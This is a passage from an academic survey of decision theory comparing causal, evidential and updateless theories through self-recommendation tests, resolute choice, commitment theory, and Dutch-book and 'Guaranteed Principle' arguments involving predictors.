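One might still think CDT has a more serious defect than utilitarianism. Much of the advice not to reason as a utilitarian is given because people calculate badly, whereas CDT implies that even a perfect calculator should change how she decides if she is going to meet a predictor.

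The contrast is not that sharp, though. As Garfinkel noted, others may also react badly to people who reason as utilitarians. Suppose the hitchhiker is a utilitarian who never miscalculates. Once in town, she would give her $1,000 to a charity instead of the driver, because it could do more good there. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. If she would have done a lot of good with the rest of her life, then by utilitarian standards she should become someone who pays. She faces the same problem as a hitchhiker who follows CDT, and miscalculation isn't the cause.

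A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a moral theory is about which aims people should have, while a decision theory is about how to pursue the aims they already have. It may be true that wellbeing is what matters even if people who believe this are bad at promoting it. But if people who accept a decision theory do badly by their own aims, that is much closer to a failure at the theory's job.

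### Asking a theory whether to use it

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, turns this thought into a test. The test applies a decision theory to the problem of choosing a decision theory, where the options are the theories and the uncertainty is about which decision problems one will face. A theory is self-recommending if it ranks itself among the permissible options, and self-undermining otherwise. Passing proves little, because a theory that permits everything also permits its own use. But Pettigrew claims that no self-undermining theory can be correct.

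Pettigrew argues that a self-undermining theory can't be correct. Suppose it were, so that the options it permits are exactly the rational ones. Then its verdict that using it is irrational would also be correct. But it could never be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct. He adds that one can't object that the theory is too hard to apply, because he assumes that anyone who uses it will succeed in picking an option it permits.

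This argument against CDT assumes that using a theory matters only through the options it leads one to pick. Pettigrew makes the same assumption in his formal test, where a theory's payoff is the payoff of the option it selects. His version of expected utility theory, in which the state of the world doesn't depend on the choice, passes easily because it always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The hitchhiker's case is different because being someone who uses CDT has an effect before she picks anything, when the driver looks at her face. A causal decision theorist can say that this effect makes CDT a bad theory to use, even though all its verdicts are correct.

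Without Pettigrew's assumption, every theory fails the test in some situation. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. MacAskill made this point in reply in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he said that the theory he would want his child to follow depends on what her world is like. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. FDT would presumably also advise her to follow another theory.

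A defender of the test therefore has to limit it to problems that don't punish people for their theory as such. The hitchhiker's case still counts, because the driver cares only whether she will pay. Parfit's Satan example shows that self-effacement isn't always a defect, but not that it is harmless when others, like the driver, respond only to what the agent would do.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also limits the test, considering only agents who expect to update properly, keep the same values and stick to the theory. He credits the idea of self-recommendation to Brian Skyrms, and points out that even a good theory will sometimes advise other agents against using it later. For example, someone may know that she will forget how a coin landed, that she will come to care only about money, or that she will start drinking if she goes to the bar.

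CDT and EDT still fail. EDT fails in the transparent Newcomb problem because, by its own standard, following a rule of always taking one box would be better. For CDT, Meacham uses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units.

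Accepting any one piece doesn't affect whether Eve accepts infinitely many, whatever she does about the others, and she enjoys eating it. She therefore accepts every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all or almost 1 by stopping after a hundred. On its wider reading, Don't Make Things Worse requires this, because refusing any piece would leave her with less apple and no safer. Parfit's defence of self-effacing theories doesn't help here, because his robbery victim benefits from a disposition to act irrationally, while Eve's loss is the combined result of her rational acts.

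Arntzenius and his co-authors reply that Eve's problem is her inability to bind herself, since if she could, CDT would recommend binding herself to stop at some point. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying she would be all right in a different situation. This defense would work if no theory could help an agent who can't bind herself, but he thinks some can. The problem may also come from the infinite sequence of offers. People may reasonably trust a principle less when it is applied infinitely many times in two minutes than when it is applied once.

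### What Demski and colleagues proved

Self-recommendation matters to people who work on AI because a system able to rewrite its own code might remove properties its designers wanted to keep. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. They regard a theory that recommends switching to another theory as in a sense inconsistent, and they set out to prove that UDT doesn't recommend switching.

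Their simplest theorem is about the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. Some of the policies available to the agent, π_m, involve modifying herself. For each of these there is another policy, eff(π_m), that produces the same outward behaviour without any modification. Where π_m has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, eff(π_m) has it pretend to do so and then behave as the rewired robot would have. The theorem assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well a policy does:

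$$\mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^{*} = \pi_m) = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^{*} = \text{eff}(\pi_m))$$

It follows that the agent never strictly prefers a policy of modifying herself, since pretending to do so is just as good. Demski and colleagues think some fairness assumption like this is unavoidable, because the environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same. The assumption excludes the driver who rescues exactly the people who have taken a pill, because he would not rescue someone who only pretended to take it.

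They don't find this theorem very satisfying, because any realistic agent would have to trust a later self whose choices she can't foresee, and an agent who settles everything in one calculation never does. They therefore turn to Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one entry of the policy at a time, and assume that coordination failures like the one with the red and green buttons don't occur. In their first attempt, the agent trusts herself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that her own decisions are good.

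In a more elaborate theorem, she reasons about her own procedure, knowing that her later choice will be the one UDT picks but not which act that is. This theorem needs stronger assumptions about other things. Each modification can change only one entry of her policy and can't trigger further modifications. She must also be certain that her choices for different observations will fit together, and must value "whatever turns out to be best" at least as highly as the best act actually deserves. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all the results as sketches.

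These theorems give some mathematical support to the idea that UDT, unlike CDT, doesn't need commitments in problems where only behaviour matters. But they always take the expectation under the prior. If the agent in Bomb used her present beliefs, she would certainly prefer to be someone who takes Right. She is content with UDT because, under UDT, she can't judge it by those beliefs, so the theorems won't persuade anyone who thinks she should use her present beliefs.

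### Assessing acts and characters separately

Several philosophers have tried to accommodate both the idea that the hitchhiker should be someone who pays and the idea that paying makes her worse off. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything one might evaluate, including acts, characters, rules and decision procedures. On this "global" version of CDT, the right act and the right character are each the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even when it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what sort of person one is.

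On MacAskill's view, the hitchhiker's payment is irrational, but the disposition that leads to it is rational. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational. The view is consistent and keeps Guaranteed Payoffs intact. Its drawback is that a person with the right character will sometimes do the wrong thing, and global CDT has no further verdict that combines the two evaluations.

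Global CDT also agrees with UDT less often than the hitchhiker case suggests. On this view, a character's value depends on its effects, which don't include predictions made before the agent could have acquired that character. In Procreation, for example, the son should, under global CDT, neither have children nor become the sort of person who would.

### Following a good plan

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier held that carrying out a good plan can itself be rational. McClennen's "resolute" agent adopts the best plan available and sticks to it, even if she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. On this view, the hitchhiker who planned to pay acts rationally when she pays at the cash machine. By 1994 Gauthier had settled on a narrower condition, that carrying out the plan must leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker meets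 this condition because she would be dead without her plan, but someone who took Garfinkel's pill and then found a bomb doesn't meet it.

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines two kinds of argument for resoluteness. One relies on it being rational not to reconsider a decision. If the hitchhiker made up her mind in the desert and has learned nothing surprising since, she may have no reason to reconsider, and so she pays. This argument suits everyday resolutions quite well, but someone facing a live bomb has a very good reason to reconsider. The other kind of argument evaluates ways of deliberating and then infers that it is rational to act on a beneficial one. Garfinkel rejects that inference when he rejects No Self-Effacement.

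Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice seems compelling from one perspective but would have to guide action from another. Someone considering the hitchhiker's whole journey can see that paying is part of the best plan. But the hitchhiker has to choose at the cash machine, when she is already out of the desert. A supporter of UDT would answer that she can still consider the whole journey at that point, though this doesn't explain why she should follow the best plan.

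Meacham goes further than McClennen and Gauthier. His "cohesive decision theory" tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever made a plan. A comprehensive strategy, *CS*, assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and its value is

$$CoEU(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

Here *iu* is her initial utility for each possible world, and *ic* is her initial probability for that world if she follows the strategy. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. This is very nearly UDT, which Dai had proposed the year before, but without the algorithms. Meacham leaves open whether to read "if" causally or evidentially. In Bomb, if the predictor ran the simulation before the agent was born, no strategy of hers could have affected it, so she takes Right on the causal reading but Left on the evidential one.

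Requiring an earlier plan makes a difference in counterfactual mugging. Nesov's agent had never thought about Omega before the coin landed, so she has no plan to be resolute about, but she should still pay according to cohesive decision theory.

### Commitment theory

In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposed conceding the word "rational" to the critics. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The central idea of commitment theory is a "great commitment", made as soon as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it takes Left in Bomb\* out of a kind of loyalty to her past self, while agreeing with MacAskill that the choice is irrational.

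The essay calls it a tautology that everyone should make this commitment, but that is true only of the cases the commitment can still influence. CDT therefore recommends only the narrower commitment of son-of-CDT. The essay answers that hardly anyone has predicted us closely enough in the past for this to matter, which is plausible for real people but doesn't help in the thought experiments. One reader also objected that making such a sweeping commitment without thinking it through would be very stupid.

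The four proposals differ over whether a costly act is itself rational, and over whether the agent needs to have planned it:

| View | Hitchhiker who planned to pay | Agent who meets Omega without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Global CDT | Paying is irrational, though the disposition is rational | Paying is irrational |
| Resolute choice | Paying is rational | Gives no reason to pay |
| Cohesive decision theory | Paying is rational | Paying is rational |
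| Commitment theory | Paying is irrational, but she should have committed to it | The same, if she made the great commitment |

Wei Dai objected to the retreat. He thought the meaning of "rational" mattered more than getting people to accept particular recommendations. He also didn't want to concede that we should make ourselves irrational while there might still be a more elegant account on which we should always do what is rational. The essay's author replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments.

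But Schmied doesn't really believe in the compromise. When a reader of his blog compared the issue to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, he replied that defenders of FDT and UDT claim something much stranger, namely that the act that looks irrational in the moment is the correct one, and he said he thinks they are right. The two facets would also give the agent in front of the bomb two different verdicts without settling which one to act on.

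### Which side begs the question

Supporters of UDT can object that Guaranteed Payoffs begs the question in its use of "maximises utility". The principle equates an act's utility with its payoff in the state the agent knows she is in. If we instead measure an act by the average value of its policy under the prior, the agent who takes Left maximises utility.

Meacham made a similar point in a footnote nine years before MacAskill's essay. People had asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He answered that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the questioner is assuming that his theory is false. If it means what cohesive decision theory recommends, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current probabilities. He thought his theory should be judged by whether its recommendations are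 intuitively correct. That standard is fair, but it makes Bomb direct evidence against the theory.

Critics can bring the same charge against the slogan that FDT gets more utility. MacAskill found Yudkowsky and Soares using it in several senses: the utility that followers of a theory get over their lives, the average utility from facing one problem repeatedly, the results in fair problems, and even the utility an agent gets in worlds other than her own. A causal decision theorist says that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so declaring FDT the winner there assumes that she has misunderstood expected utility.

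Bensinger denied that his argument was circular. He said it would be circular if defenders of CDT didn't want utility, but that they do. He thought the arguments for CDT were either circular or rested on a feeling that it was right. But wanting more utility doesn't determine whether to compare all the agents who might meet a predictor or only those who have met this bomb.

An argument isn't circular just because opponents reject one of its premises, and a principle can be good evidence if people have reason to believe it before they take sides. Guaranteed Payoffs and the narrow reading of Don't Make Things Worse meet this standard fairly well, while the wider reading meets it poorly. The claim that people who would pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker live longer on average is also neutral between the two sides, but the inference that paying is therefore rational is not.

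### Where the principles get their authority

Bensinger also asked what could make Don't Make Things Worse correct. If two alien species disagree about how many protons a carbon atom has, they can examine carbon atoms, and if they disagree about whether pawns can move backwards, they can consult the rules of chess. He thought that even a disagreement about whether suffering is valuable is about what is encoded in the brains of those doing the valuing. He wanted a similar account of the principle, or at least an admission that nobody has one yet.

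He considered two possible accounts. The principle might express something that people value for its own sake, but he doubted that a "warm glow of feeling causally efficacious" could outweigh the other things they want. Alternatively, following the principle might be more useful than following UDT, but he thought this was false. His objection to the second account is right about the general habit of following the principle, at least among people who meet predictors, but wrong about the agent who has already seen the bomb, for whom following it is extremely useful. A defender can say that the principle's authority consists in this usefulness, because the principle applies only to people in that position.

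UDT faces the same question. Whether one policy has a higher average than another under some prior is a matter of fact, but such facts don't settle whether a person ought to act on the average once she knows which case she is in. Bensinger's demand is reasonable, and neither side has met it.

He suggested that CDT feels right anyway because people picture themselves as free agents standing outside the world and acting on it, when their decisions are in fact the output of a physical process that a predictor can study. If they thought of themselves as they think of a factory robot, they would see nothing odd in a rule that works 99% of the time and fails in the rest. Garfinkel suspected that this argument would make it senseless to criticize either choice, since if the agent who one-boxes could not have done otherwise, neither could the one who two-boxes. Bensinger replied that a decision is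 still a decision when something determines it, which seems right. But a causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold the contents of the boxes fixed, because her reason for doing so is that they are in the past.

### Whether there is a correct criterion at all

Another participant wondered why anyone expected a single correct criterion. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked votes satisfies a short list of conditions that all seem desirable, and people concluded that there is no perfect voting system. Likewise, no criterion can satisfy both Don't Make Things Worse and No Self-Effacement. The participant asked what is left to argue about once everyone agrees that CDT satisfies the first and that UDT is the better general policy.

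Garfinkel accepted that there might be no correct criterion, because the idea itself might be confused. But he didn't think the conflict showed this. When people find that two of their beliefs about something can't both be true, they usually give up one of them. Someone who thinks a politician is incompetent, and also that he is skilfully carrying out an evil plan, should drop one of these opinions rather than conclude that the politician doesn't exist.

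The participant answered that we have other evidence that the politician exists. For a criterion of rightness, intuitions are most of the evidence, and "rational" may be a jumble of overlapping ideas that usually apply together, but not in strange cases. This is a good reply to the example, but voting suggests a limit to it, because people who know Arrow's theorem still have to count votes somehow, and some methods are plainly worse than others. If no criterion is correct, Guaranteed Payoffs can't show that UDT is false, nor can self-effacement show that CDT is. Each would still count against the theory, and how much may depend on whether one is designing an agent or standing in front of the box.

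## Sure losses accepted by causal and evidential theory

CDT and EDT agents never take the worse of two acts when they know exactly what each would yield. UDT agents sometimes do, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs. But the principle applies only to one choice at a time. Someone who can predict CDT and EDT agents can lead them through a series of choices that each satisfy the principle but together are certain to leave them worse off than another series open to them.

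### An offer that CDT agents accept

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted which box, if any, he would buy, and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. She and the buyer both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

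Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an expected 25 cents. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing. A UDT agent also buys nothing, because a policy of buying loses money on average under the prior.

A CDT agent can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 and box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Adding these gives

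$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \geq 1$$

At least one box must therefore have a 50% chance or better of containing $3. He calculates that this box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it and expects to gain 50 cents or more. Once he has paid, his choice becomes part of his evidence, and he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The purchase violates neither Guaranteed Payoffs nor Don't Make Things Worse, because the buyer doesn't know where the money is and may win $2. He loses money only on average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain.

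The seller now makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to any choice on Tuesday. If he is a CDT agent, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

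Philosophers call a series of deals like this a Dutch book, because the agent accepts each deal and together they guarantee a loss. The buyer's plan to use CDT on Tuesday makes this one possible. An EDT agent who knew on Monday that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents.

### What causal decision theorists can reply

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which matters because a causal decision theorist might object that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, she can profit by putting any sum between $2 and $2.22 in the other one. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a computer program, a seller who has its code can predict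 it perfectly.

The buyer could also toss a coin to choose a box. Under CDT, this is never strictly better than choosing a box directly, so some CDT agents will not do it. The seller can deter the others by watching for a coin and emptying both boxes if the buyer uses one. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would choose a box directly.

Schwarz gives a better reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks an option is rational only if it still looks best once the agent has settled on it. A buyer who settles on box 1 expects it to be empty and box 2 to be full, so he ought to change his mind. The same happens if he settles on box 2. If he settles on buying nothing, he expects both boxes to be full. No option passes this test, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, has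 no reason to pay on Monday, and does better than an EDT agent.

If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz is less sure what to say. Perhaps buying nothing is still better than buying, or perhaps no option is either permissible or forbidden. On the second view, a buyer who expects to buy a box foolishly on Tuesday should pay the 20 cents. But CDT would not have endorsed buying the box, so the loss would not result from following its advice.

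The reply protects CDT but leaves a predictable buyer without advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a serious gap because they want a theory that works for predictable agents, including AI systems whose programs determine their behaviour.

They also consider a modified CDT, "policy-CDT", under which the buyer does on Tuesday what he would have committed to on Monday, so he refuses both offers. But he still buys a box if Tuesday's offer is the only one. Policy-CDT can also make trivial choices important. Suppose a predictor examines an agent on Friday and presents Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the agent had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, policy-CDT can recommend one-boxing, because that is what the agent would have committed to on Thursday. Without the peppermint, there is no decision before the prediction, and policy-CDT recommends taking both boxes.

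Another change is to let the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 under another, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gets him $1,000 more under every set. This seems a promising fix for someone who wants to keep two-boxing, though it gives up the usual assumption that a rational agent assigns a single probability to each proposition.

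### Paying not to look

EDT agents refuse the seller's offers, but they will pay to remain ignorant. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box unless she pays them $1. The predictor reliably foresees both the payment and the final choice, and has already filled the closed box if the prediction was that the agent would end up taking only that box.

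An EDT agent who sees the contents will take both boxes, whatever she sees, so with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she expects $11,000 if she looks. If she doesn't look, she will take only the closed box, and she expects $990,000 less the $1 fee. She therefore pays the fee, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

The EDT agent could have saved the fee by looking and then taking one box regardless. But she can't make that choice before she looks, and Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it afterward. A UDT agent keeps her dollar, looks, and takes one box even if it is empty. She avoids the EDT agent's loss only because she is willing to violate Guaranteed Payoffs. A CDT agent also keeps her dollar, since she will take both boxes whether or not she looks.

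It sounds absurd to pay to avoid information that is free and true. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, examine a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, on which an agent should never expect to lose by making a free observation before she chooses. Write *Cr(p)* for her probability of learning *p*. The theorem then says that

$$\sum_{p} Cr(p)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid p) \;\geq\; \max_{a} EU(a)$$

On the left she chooses the best act for each thing she might learn, and on the right she chooses one act without learning anything. The left side can't be smaller, because she could choose that same act whatever she learned.

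The theorem assumes that observing doesn't affect anything that determines how well the agent's acts turn out. Looking into Newcomb's box doesn't move the money, but for an EDT agent, deciding to look is evidence that the box is empty, because she knows she will then take both boxes. Her probability that it is full is 99% if she pays not to look and 1% if she looks. The two sides of the theorem's inequality therefore use different probabilities, so the theorem gives her no reason to look.

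Ahmed and Salow argue that declining free information can make sense even without a predictor. One of their cases is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the agent the hand's position only to within one step either way. She may bet that the position is odd or that it is even, paying 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she is right. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so she buys the "even" ticket and loses. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads her to buy the losing ticket, so she does better not to look. The case depends on the disputed claim that people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is.

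The other case involves exact information. A lottery will draw a number from 1 to 100. The agent can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing if the number is 1, $5 million if it is 2 to 11, and $1 million otherwise. Suppose she prefers the certain million, but would gamble if she learned that the number was 11 or lower, because she would then have a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If the number is higher, both options pay the same. Learning whether it is 11 or lower could therefore only lead her to take the gamble she now rejects, so a bookmaker could charge her $1 for not telling her. Standard expected utility theory rules out her combination of preferences, but some decision theorists allow it.

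Ahmed and Salow conclude that it is safer to advise agents to make their act depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. An agent who follows this advice chooses a policy, as a UDT agent does. The policy may prescribe the same act for every answer. Looking before acting is a good idea only when it amounts to choosing the best policy. It doesn't for an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem, because she would choose in advance to take one box whatever is inside, but knows that she would take both after looking.

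Isaacs and Levinstein think another case is worse for EDT, because the payment doesn't protect the agent from any later choice. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. They put him through two rounds in which a light flashes, and wipe his memory after each. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice.

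If John sees red and doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, this may be the second round, where an earlier payment could have made the light red whatever the coin showed, or where the first light may have been green. His confidence should then be lower, between 50% and 90%. EDT recommends paying for this reason, although the payment can't change how the coin landed. The prior chance of tails is one half whatever John's policy is, so a UDT agent keeps the dollar, as a CDT agent does.

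Paying makes John poorer whether the coin landed heads or tails, so it violates the wider reading of Don't Make Things Worse. It doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because he doesn't know how the coin landed. The calculation assumes a particular view of how people should reason when they have lost track of time. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on a rival view, paying wouldn't lower John's confidence that he faces torture.

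### Spencer's Guaranteed Principle

*An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) uses the Guaranteed Principle, whose name is easily confused with MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose an agent cares only about money. A decision *guarantees* a sum if she knows that some particular option would yield it, and *forces* a sum if she knows that every option would. The principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum.

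MacAskill's principle is about which act an agent should choose within a decision, and it applies only if she knows what every act would yield. The Guaranteed Principle is about which decision she would rather face, and the better decision can include options with unknown payoffs. Spencer derives it from the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. She would rather be forced to take $40 than $35, and adding options to the $40 can't make her worse off.

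The argument against CDT uses the Frustrater, a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* An agent can take an envelope containing $40, or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all $100 in B if he expected her to take A, and all of it in A if he expected her to take B. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

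Whatever probabilities a CDT agent gives to the three predictions, the causal expected values of the two boxes add up to $100. At least one box therefore has an expected value of $50 or more, so she takes a box instead of the envelope. The predictor has usually foreseen which box she will take, so she usually gets nothing. An EDT agent takes the envelope.

Now suppose that the agent first chooses between two rooms. In Room 1 she receives $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. She can guarantee herself $40 in Room 2, so the Guaranteed Principle requires her to prefer it. A CDT agent who knows that she always follows CDT expects to pick an empty box there, so she takes the $35. Spencer also gives an example with a less reliable predictor, in which she values Room 2 at $26 and still avoids it. If CDT were true, a perfectly rational agent would know that she always follows it. Since such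 an agent violates the principle, Spencer concludes that CDT is false.

The restriction to perfectly rational agents is essential because only they never need to protect themselves from their own future choices. Someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick the worst available option would be right to prefer a decision with fewer options. Spencer accepts that a CDT agent is also sensible to choose Room 1, given what she would do in Room 2. In his view, her mistake is being someone who would take a box in Room 2.

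Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. On a theory of risk aversion due to Lara Buchak, an agent can give less weight to her chances of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box. Then each box has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. Its value to her is

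$$0.75^2 \times \$50 + 0.25^2 \times \$50 = \$31.25$$

She therefore takes the envelope, even though she calculates causally. But if she is confident enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, she expects $50 in each box and prefers a box. Solomon accepts that his version of CDT permits taking the envelope but doesn't always require it.

The Guaranteed Principle also counts against UDT. Suppose Omega's coin in counterfactual mugging has landed tails, and the agent can pay $50 to leave before Omega asks her for $100. Omega predicted only whether she would pay if she stayed. Her best policy is to pay the $100 if she stays, but to leave first. Under the prior, this policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $4,975, compared with $4,950 for staying and paying. So she pays $50 to leave, although she knows she could stay, refuse, and lose nothing. Like the CDT agent in Room 1,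 she pays to avoid a choice because she would choose a costly option.

### One act or a series of acts

Spencer doesn't think a certain loss always shows irrationality. In a case he adapts from Arif Ahmed, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt otherwise. Before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

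| Choices | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box alone, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

A CDT agent knows she will bet "right", since the predictor is reliable whatever she does. If she thinks the money and the debt are equally likely, taking only the opaque box is worth −$25 on average. So she takes both boxes and is certain to lose $15, when she could have guaranteed a gain of $25.

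Spencer finds each of these choices rational. He compares the agent at the two times to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Her earlier self expects to gain $10 by taking both boxes, whichever bet she will make. Her later self expects to gain $30 by betting "right", whichever boxes she took, if the predictor is accurate 90% of the time. Ahmed and Salow report a similar defence of the lottery player who pays not to learn about her number. It holds that rationality constrains what a person does at each moment, not what she does over time.

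This defence doesn't work for the two rooms. Suppose the CDT agent thinks boxes A and B are equally likely to contain the $100. By her causal calculation, either box is worth $50 and the envelope is worth $40, both before and after she enters Room 2. Her earlier and later selves agree that every option there is better than $35, so a conflict between them can't explain why she chooses Room 1.

Schwarz also doubts the comparison, although he defends CDT. He discusses a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in which an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent is expected to end up with, $100 in the next one, and an invoice for $100 in the one before. If the agent intends to keep her box, it is probably empty and the next one probably contains $100,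 so exchanging looks better by $40. If she intends to exchange it, her box probably contains the invoice and the next one is probably empty, so exchanging also looks better by $40. A CDT agent therefore pays and usually ends up $60 poorer, while an EDT agent keeps her box and breaks even.

Gallow suggests that the agent's successive selves are like people who ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals. Schwarz objects that this can't happen among people who all care only about the total, as the agent's earlier and later selves do here. That objection seems too general, because Ahmed's case shows that people with the same aim can still thwart each other if their beliefs differ. Schwarz instead compares Gallow's case to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects both a CDT agent and an EDT agent to pick box A at first, the CDT agent will find a bill in it and the EDT agent will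 find it empty.

Schwarz is also unconvinced that a rational agent must remain willing to carry out a plan she could rationally have chosen at the start. In one of his examples, an infallible predictor foresees whether an agent will press each of two buttons. If the predictor expects the agent to press only the first, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expects anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Pressing both, for $10, is the only plan that gives the agent no reason to change her mind. Once she has pressed the first button, though, stopping there also gives her no reason to change her mind, and it pays $12. On the version of CDT that Schwarz finds attractive, she should then abandon her plan, which gains her $2.

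Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that changing one's mind in this way is sometimes harmless. An EDT agent who would bind herself to one-boxing before looking into transparent boxes takes both after looking, because her choice is then no longer evidence about the contents. The buyer, by contrast, learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday and loses no influence over them. He just treats Tuesday's choice differently once it is his present choice. They add that many people accept expected utility theory because violating it exposes people to Dutch books, and that it would be odd for those who accept it on this ground to ignore a Dutch book against CDT.

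These are good reasons to count a certain loss over several choices against a theory, but this objection is weaker than MacAskill's. On Monday the buyer can't choose to refuse both offers, because he can't yet make Tuesday's choice. If he is right about what he will do on Tuesday, paying 20 cents is his cheapest option on Monday. The agent who takes Left in Bomb, however, could immediately take Right for $100, and nothing she does later could raise that cost.
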